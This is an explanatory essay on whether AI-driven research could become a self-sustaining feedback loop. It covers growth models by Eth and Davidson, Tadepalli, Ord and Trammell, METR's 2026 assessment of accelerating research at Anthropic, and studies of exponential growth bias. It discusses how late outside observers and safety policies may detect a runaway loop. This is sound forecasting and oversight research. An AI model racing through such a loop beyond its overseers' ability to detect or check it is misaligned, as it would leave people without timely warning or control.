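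Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. If each doubling keeps requiring 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes 75% as long, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling requires three times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. In general, if each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as many papers as the last, it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

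This r is the first of the three terms in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort, so the other two terms multiply to one and the condition depends only on r. Today AI does only part of the research, so an r above one does not yet mean that progress can sustain its own acceleration.

Eth and Davidson estimate r at about 1 to 4 from the history of several kinds of software, then reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for the fixed hardware. Tadepalli lists other estimates near the threshold of one: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most of the uncertainty ranges include one.

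In Tadepalli's own model, two conditions must both hold. AI must learn new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold back progress. It must also become efficient fast enough to supply more and more research labour, because otherwise the same computing power has to cover a growing range of tasks. The central estimate for new tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

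Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He chose the simulations' input ranges to span the published evidence, so this figure is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

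If r is close to one, knowing its precise value would help little in predicting the first few months. Suppose that AI takes over all the research and the first doubling of software takes a month. Four doublings would take 3.7 months with r at 1.07 and 4.2 months with r at 0.95. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about 8 and 12 months respectively. Progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second, but both would transform the software within a year, and a noisy measurement could not distinguish them in the first few months.

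The letter r has several meanings in this literature. The table includes one from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord about how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

| Source | Symbol | Meaning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic models | r | Growth rate per unit of time | 0 |
| Burtsev | r | Baseline productivity of research | None |
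| Eth and Davidson | r | Doublings of software per doubling of total research | 1 |
| Ord | r | The power of A in the equation dA/dt = kA^r | 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | R | Research effort | None |

Two of these have the same threshold but different values. Eth and Davidson's r is λ/β, where λ measures how strongly extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord's is 1 + λ − β. Both exceed one whenever λ exceeds β, but if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the first is 1.2 and the second is 1.1.

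### Generation time and accelerating doublings

Ord starts from the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the ability of AI to do research. If r is above one, A reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens because the equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next, whereas in reality each round of improvement takes time.

Ord therefore models progress as a series of steps, each lasting one generation time. If the generation time has a lower limit, only finitely many steps fit into any period, so A stays finite no matter how much each step adds, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. A can reach infinity in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit, as it would if it halved with each step. In an example by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the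 computers they run on in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, and the speed reaches infinity after four years.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but improving the way companies train models takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. The fastest loops involve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so on their own they would probably soon run out of improvements.

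The generation time is different from the doubling time. A loop that doubles capability with each one-second pass has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it with each two-second pass, but half the generation time. If each pass multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time can keep falling while the generation time stays the same.

The growth is hard to notice at first, long before infinity becomes relevant. Suppose each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, which means an r of about 2.1 as Eth and Davidson define it. All the doublings together then take 3.3 times as long as the first one.

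| Share of the total time | Doublings so far | Size relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 4 |
| 75% | 3.9 | 15 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 88 |
| 99% | 12.9 | 7,700 |

The first half of the total time brings fewer than two doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold increase takes 39 months, and the next thousandfold increase takes 33 days. Someone who measured the doubling time at the thousandfold point would get about ten days. If they assumed it would stay constant, they would expect the next thousandfold increase to take more than three months, about three times as long as it would actually take.

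As with a disease whose R rises slowly, a short warning time follows a long quiet period. Eth and Davidson warn that by the time AI companies notice software progress accelerating, it may be too late to start putting the necessary precautions in place.

A lower limit on the doubling time would lengthen the warning time far more than it would lengthen the quiet period. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month, for example because each one requires a new training run. The first thousandfold increase would then take 40 months instead of 39, but the next would take ten months instead of 33 days. Early growth would be the same with or without the limit, so it could not show whether the limit exists. Information about generation times could show this, and Ord suggests that AI companies report theirs, especially for the main stages of training.

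Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity. Suppose an AI's capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), the same kind of curve as for a disease whose growth rate rises steadily. This growth looks explosive, but capability would remain finite at every date. Evidence that returns are above one makes an explosion more likely, but the outcome depends on whether they stay above one.

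A dramatic rise on one measure may be weak evidence of AI's ability to do research. A time horizon, for example, could rise without limit simply because an AI had become perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test, even if it still lacked abilities the test doesn't cover, such as creativity or learning efficiently from a few examples.

### Limits that could end the growth early

Self-sustaining growth can also end while it is still too small to notice, as it does in Burtsev's weakly supercritical scenario. An epidemic with a high R runs out of susceptible people only after infecting much of the population, but AI research could run out of easy improvements much earlier.

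Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, so early measurements of feedback could come from those areas and overstate how long the feedback will last.

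Computing power could be a broader limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the first, the two are good substitutes, so more AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware. In the second, which accounts for experiments that must grow with the largest AI systems, labour can replace almost none of the computing power. The answer depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

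A limit on computing power need not keep the growth small. One calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes that labour and computing power are moderately hard to substitute for each other. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers, software progress would become about thirty times as fast as it is now before limited computing power stopped it from accelerating further.

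Scarce hardware could also hide feedback. In Burtsev's model, a shortage of computing power limits which systems companies can deploy but does not necessarily change R. Software could then keep improving while publicly available AI improves more slowly. Measurements of released products would miss some of the growth until new data centres opened.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit on parallel research that the usual models leave out. Some research steps have to happen in order, and people or AIs working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Likewise, a million AI researchers would be useful only if they could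 divide up the work and combine their results.

Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast the tools for coordinating research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual models still apply. If they improve more slowly, an explosion could take longer or not happen at all, and automation might raise the growth rate of technology once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In that case, a historical r above one would not be enough to predict an explosion. Nobody has measured how fast these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to different-sized teams of AI agents and comparing their progress.

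Most of these limits assume that hardware stays fixed or grows slowly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes an economic loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, so these loops might not help in the first months, but they could restart growth that had stalled for lack of computing power.

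Growth below the threshold can still be fast. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7, the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Progress slows from the start, but software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year.

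## Measuring the feedback at Anthropic in 2026

From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. Progress could double in pace with a feedback loop well below the threshold or one that has just passed it.

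### METR's assessment

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR relies on donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

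The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In findings published on 5 November, METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

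The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

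The public cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR considers much of the removed evidence open to several interpretations.

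### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic's acceleration could be a delayed version of one that happened elsewhere before AI could help much with research. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, found that the best score across all companies began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Around that time, companies began using reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. The slope of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration needs a different explanation from OpenAI's.

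METR replies that other factors may have helped start the acceleration, but it thinks AI is now the main one sustaining it. Most of the evidence for this is not public, and the public trend is inconclusive. OpenAI kept up its faster pace of progress after 2024 without much help from coding agents, so a faster pace can last without feedback. A better test would be whether OpenAI speeds up a second time, now that its researchers also have capable agents.

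The trend may also combine a jump with a smaller change in slope. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from a new and larger family, scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace. The later Claude Opus 4.7, from the older family, was only one point above the line. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits well. But METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in pace afterwards.

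Computing power for experiments is a further candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

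(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would give 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Whether the extra computing power counts as feedback depends on the question. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made research more productive, AI was an indirect cause of all the progress that followed. But this part of the loop needs money and chips, so it could not continue if the supply of hardware stopped growing.

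### Shares of code and research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A securities filing in October put the figure for September at over 90%.

The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times, a more than fivefold increase in one quarter. METR's estimate of 1.9 for the whole year makes a similar jump in the pace of progress unlikely. Anthropic believes the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

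A broader measure is the share of research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Models can rate a lot of work, but a model may misjudge how much another model contributed, and switching to a newer rater could change the result even if the work stayed the same.

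These shares measure how much Claude is used, not R. R depends on how much further progress an improvement causes, which requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without speeding it up, if people would have finished the same work just as quickly. It could also lead very little of the research but have a large effect, for example by removing one obstacle that held up everyone else.

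Some of Claude's work would not have been done otherwise, and it may be worth less than its volume suggests. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Such work greatly increases the amount of code and the estimated hours saved, but Anthropic had been putting off such tasks because they were not worth four years of an engineer's time.

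Even a share of 100% would not show that R is above one, because progress can still slow after full automation, as in one of Eth and Davidson's examples.

### Felt and measured speed-ups

Researchers can estimate how much AI helps them by imagining working without it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

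METR's 2025 randomised trial of software developers shows how wrong such estimates can be. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. This means they thought AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast.

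The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up described by METR (2026) in February, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. The true gains were probably larger, because developers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it for a comparison. METR's proposed remedies include shorter, more intensive experiments, in which developers may be more willing to follow the rules.

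The wording of a survey matters too. In a survey published in May, METR asked separately how much AI changed the speed and the value of people's work. Someone who finishes a minor task ten times as fast may add little of value. In the same month, METR reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it.

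Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, also estimated the speed-up indirectly, from the eightfold rise in merged code. If each line is worth as much as before 2025, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the jump to 45 times makes it harder to accept that each line is worth as much as before.

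Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of progress instead. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The steps are:

- Progress in AI comes from both better software and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's role, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
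- Software progress depends about equally on research labour and experiment compute. If only labour increases, it must therefore grow by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's result, but this agreement depends on the second step. If experiment compute grew in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli suggests, tripling both would triple the pace of software progress, and AI would not need to have multiplied labour by nine.

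### A doubled pace on either side of the threshold

Suppose that hiring and new hardware alone would keep progress at a steady pace, and that each improvement leads to R more. If R is below one, the chain formula applies again, and the pace levels off at 1/(1 − R) times that steady pace. A doubled pace therefore corresponds to an R of 0.5. Burtsev's model gives the same result if research inputs grow exponentially and difficulty rises at a constant rate.

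METR's estimates imply a slightly lower R. The total pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which is 38% of the total. Once a subcritical loop has levelled off, R equals the share of progress due to feedback, just as it equals the share of measles cases caught locally when case numbers are steady. R would then be about 0.4. A total pace of 1.3 would make it about 0.2, and a pace of 3 would make it about 0.5.

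However, the feedback may not have levelled off. The table shows the pace of progress in three cases, with feedback starting after generation 0. In the last column, R is 0.2 in the first generation and rises by 0.2 in each generation after that.

| Generation | R stays at 0.5 | R stays at 1.1 | R rises by 0.2 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
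| 3 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 3.5 |

A pace of about two could mean that a loop with R below one has nearly reached its limit, or that a loop with R above one is only one generation old. It could also mean that R is now 0.6 and will reach one in two more generations, which would take a year if a generation lasts six months and three months if it lasts six weeks.

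The next few measurements of the pace would help distinguish the cases in the three columns. One generation later, the pace would be about 1.9, 3.3 and 2.5 respectively. A single new estimate with an interval as wide as METR's, from 1.5 to 2.8, might rule out 3.3 but could not distinguish 1.9 from 2.5. A pace that stayed near two for several generations would be good evidence that R is below one. It would also fit nostalgebraist's explanation, in which reasoning training raised the pace once and feedback plays little part.

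A rising pace would be harder to interpret, because progress in the last column speeds up by a larger amount each time even while R is below one. The neutron count in Chicago Pile-1 likewise went off the scale before the pile was critical. Researchers would have to measure the feedback loop itself to tell whether R was still rising toward one or already above it.

The pace may also become harder to measure more precisely. Bot Mutiny reports that the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, with the best models close to full marks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) describe the same problem more generally in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Unlike in an epidemic, where growth is hard to measure early because there are too few cases, growth in AI can become hard to measure just as it matters most, because the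 tests have become too easy.

### Measuring the loop directly

Researchers could separately measure each part of the loop in Burtsev's model and the length of the cycle. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop in a similar way and finds that METR's evidence strengthens the case for some links more than others. Davidson thinks that better AI supplies much more research labour than expected, but still finds it plausible that scarce computing power will limit the benefit later. Davidson concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating.

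**The effect of better AI on research output.** A company could give a new model to some randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and compare the two groups' results. The other teams should keep using the previous model, because R depends on what each improvement adds. A poll that compares Mythos Preview with no AI measures the combined effect of every model so far.

If similar teams typically differ in output by about 50%, a handful of teams in each group would usually be enough to detect a doubling of output, but detecting a 20% gain would take about a hundred teams in each group, more than most companies could spare. Judges would also need to rate the value of the results without knowing which model a team had used.

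Until someone runs such an experiment, Anthropic's polls allow a rough guess. The reported speed-up rose from four times in March to about twelve times in the autumn. The index has recently risen by 29 points a year, according to dprkay, so it would have gained about 17 points if the two polls were seven months apart. Each point would then have added about 7% to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15% per point. This estimate puts the loop below the threshold, but it combines informal self-reports with an index that may not match the one they used.

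**The fraction of gains that reaches the next model.** A research success adds to the feedback loop only if a later model benefits from it, and many ideas that work in a small test fail in a full-sized model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

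Researchers could measure this fraction by taking a random sample of improvements proposed by AI and recording how many make it into the next model. They could then estimate each improvement's effect by training smaller models with and without it. These records would also show delays in human review. Anthropic expects review to become a bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

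**The length of the cycle.** A company knows when someone proposed an improvement, when a training run first included it and when researchers began using the resulting model. Publishing the average intervals between these dates would reveal little about the improvements. If a cycle takes six months, the year that METR studied contained only two generations, which may be too few for the full effect of feedback to appear. If it takes six weeks, the year contained more than eight, enough for a loop with a constant R of 0.5 to have levelled off.

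Anthropic could measure how fast improvements are getting harder to find by having a few teams keep the same staff, computing power and AI model for a year while the rest of the company moves on. The teams would start from the latest software each time, so any fall in the size of the improvements they found would reflect the rising difficulty. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

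Anthropic proposes to publish different measurements of how much of its research AI leads, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first and third would help outsiders follow changes in the company's research, but outsiders could not calculate R from either without also knowing the causal effect of each improvement. During METR's visit, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety.

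### Late detection outside the company

People outside Anthropic had less evidence and received it later, because they see the newest models last, and those are the best evidence of whether progress is speeding up. The public graph of the company's progress includes unreleased models, which make a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the released models could still believe in a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Adding more recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the old pace, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9 times.

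The evidence available in the spring had pointed the other way. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. In one of Anthropic's surveys, only one of 18 researchers considered the model a full replacement for an entry-level research scientist.

Anthropic's public statements also sounded less alarming than its private estimates. In its August risk report, the company announced that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it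 considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so "about two" would have been more informative than "not yet two".

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning level. The company reaches it if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. If R rises slowly, the pace doubles when R is about 0.5, before the loop becomes self-sustaining at R = 1. If R rises quickly compared with the length of a cycle, the doubling comes later, when R may already be above one.

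In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this level. Cotra interprets METR's evidence as showing that it already had. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning level.

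Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence also has some merit. If details of its methods helped other laboratories improve their models, publishing those details would strengthen the feedback between companies and raise R for the group. Publishing averages, such as the length of a cycle or the fraction of improvements that survive, would carry less of this risk than publishing the methods.

METR's assessment became public sixteen weeks after 15 July. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months.

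## How people and forecasters read early growth

METR's findings changed some forecasters' minds within days and barely moved others, although all of them could read the same report. People must judge where growth will lead as well as measure it. Psychologists have studied that judgement since the 1970s and have consistently found exponential growth bias, a tendency to project compounding growth as if it were closer to linear than it is.

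### Experiments on exponential growth bias

In a typical experiment from *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer was about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

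The errors followed a pattern, which Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise. People seem to apply a constant growth factor, as they should, but one that is much too small. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, their answers fit a factor of

αe^(βb),

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the pollution index would grow by 22% a year instead of 172% and reach only about 400. The same mistake would make an R of 2.5 look like 1.2. As the title of the 1978 study indicates, more data points did not help.

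People make the same error about epidemics. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how an outbreak with 974 cases would develop over 30 days. They gave one group the daily growth rate and the other the doubling time. Between 102 and 116 people in each group answered each question.

| Question | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times | Correct answer |
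|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 5,000 | 15,000 | About 13,000 |
| Cases after fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 15,000 | 256,000 | About 1 million |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth from fast to slow | 8,600 | 82,000 | About 985,000 |

The median answer for growth of 26% a day was close to the correct answer for 9% a day. When growth was stated as a doubling time, the median answer for fast growth was still only a quarter of the true figure, but that is equivalent to counting eight doublings instead of ten.

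People did worst on the third question, although its correct answer is just the difference between the other two. In a related experiment from *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, about two-thirds of the people given growth rates estimated fewer avoided cases than the difference between their own estimates for fast and slow growth. About three-quarters of those given doubling times did the same.

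*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans in late March 2020, when reported US cases were doubling every three days. Each study had more than 500 participants, according to a summary on therapytoronto.ca. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

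The respondents' guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had not simply assumed that the epidemic was small. Sensible doubt about whether growth would continue can't explain the error either, because they were asked about the past.

### Corrections that helped

In their second study, Lammers and colleagues warned half the participants that many people wrongly assume linear growth, and told them the doubling time. This made their guesses more accurate, though still too low, and increased their support for social distancing. Earlier researchers had found the bias very hard to correct, and it persists when people are paid for accuracy and among people with more mathematical training. Lammers and colleagues suggest that the pandemic made their participants more willing to listen.

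A doubling time helps only if people use it. In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number on four dates in between, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's.

Charts can help too, but they can also cause errors. Exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so extending it by eye gives a reasonable answer. In Hutzler and colleagues' *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people each made predictions from 20 charts. They underestimated most on ordinary scales and at later stages of the epidemic, and their predictions were much closer on logarithmic scales.

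In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), people shown charts with a linear scale were about 90% accurate when describing them, but about 40% chose the wrong answer when they had to compare curves and predict future growth. Logarithmic scales helped with prediction, but people misread the small marks between the labels and overestimated the growth on one question. A simpler method is to leave out the chart and give the earlier data as plain numbers. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2021) showed that this reduced people's bias in predicting growth.

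### When ignoring small numbers is sound

Outside the laboratory, early growth may stop, so a low forecast can be reasonable. In January 1976, a new strain of swine influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught the virus. American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn (Neustadt and Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair*, 1978). The virus never spread beyond the base. Researchers later linked the vaccine to about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

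The officials had some reason for their fear. *Transmissibility of swine flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (Lessler et al., 2007) estimated that R was about 1.2 on the base. If R had been as high outside the crowded barracks, each introduction of the virus would still have had a five-in-six chance of dying out, and the chance of ten introductions all dying out would have been about one in six.

The right moment to react depends on how common dangerous outbreaks are and how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose that one in every 100 new diseases has an R of 2, and the other 99 have an R of 0.8. In the simplest epidemic model, a chain of infections that starts with one person has a probability of (1 − q)/(1 − qⁿ), where q = 1/R, of ever having n people infected at the same time. About half of the chains with an R of 2 reach each of the larger sizes in the table, but very few of the chains with an R of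 0.8 do.

| People infected at once | Share of chains with R = 0.8 that get this far | Probability that R is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 12% | 4% |
| 10 | 3% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 40 | 0.003% | 99% |

Someone who dismissed every disease that reached ten infections would be right 86% of the time. Whether that is wise depends on two costs. Let C be the cost of reacting, which is wasted if the disease would have died out anyway, and let L be the extra harm from waiting until the next row of the table if R is 2. If waiting would expose most false alarms, it is better to react now when

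p × L > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the probability in the last column. If the two costs are equal, the moment comes at 20 infections. If delay costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it comes at ten, although this produces about six false alarms for every real one. If delay costs only a tenth as much, it makes sense to wait for 40.

A sceptic in this example can reasonably wait because the evidence arrives quickly. If a disease has an R of 2 and a generation time of five days, infections grow from ten to 40 in about a week. But if authorities detect only one infection in 100, they will not have counted 40 until about 4,000 people are infected, which takes more than three weeks longer. Base rates also stop being useful once better information is available. By the end of January 2020, several teams had estimated that COVID-19 had an R above two, so the base rate for unknown diseases no longer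 applied to it.

### The February 2020 comparison

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna drew lessons for AI from COVID-19 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, AI becomes more powerful over years instead of days or weeks, which should give people time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had failed to use them.

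Yudkowsky described a related difficulty in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). People who see smoke often wait to find out whether others are worried. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent signal for AI.

Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, brought the comparison to a far larger audience in February 2026 with the essay *Something Big Is Happening*. Shumer asked readers to remember February 2020, when few people were paying attention to the virus, and suggested that AI was now at the stage where concern seems overblown. The essay described AI that could do Shumer's technical work almost unaided, and quoted OpenAI's statement that one of its models had been instrumental in creating itself.

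The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, objected that the essay gave no data on how reliable these systems were. Shumer had cited METR's time horizons, but Marcus pointed out that these require success in only half of attempts and cover programming, not work in general.

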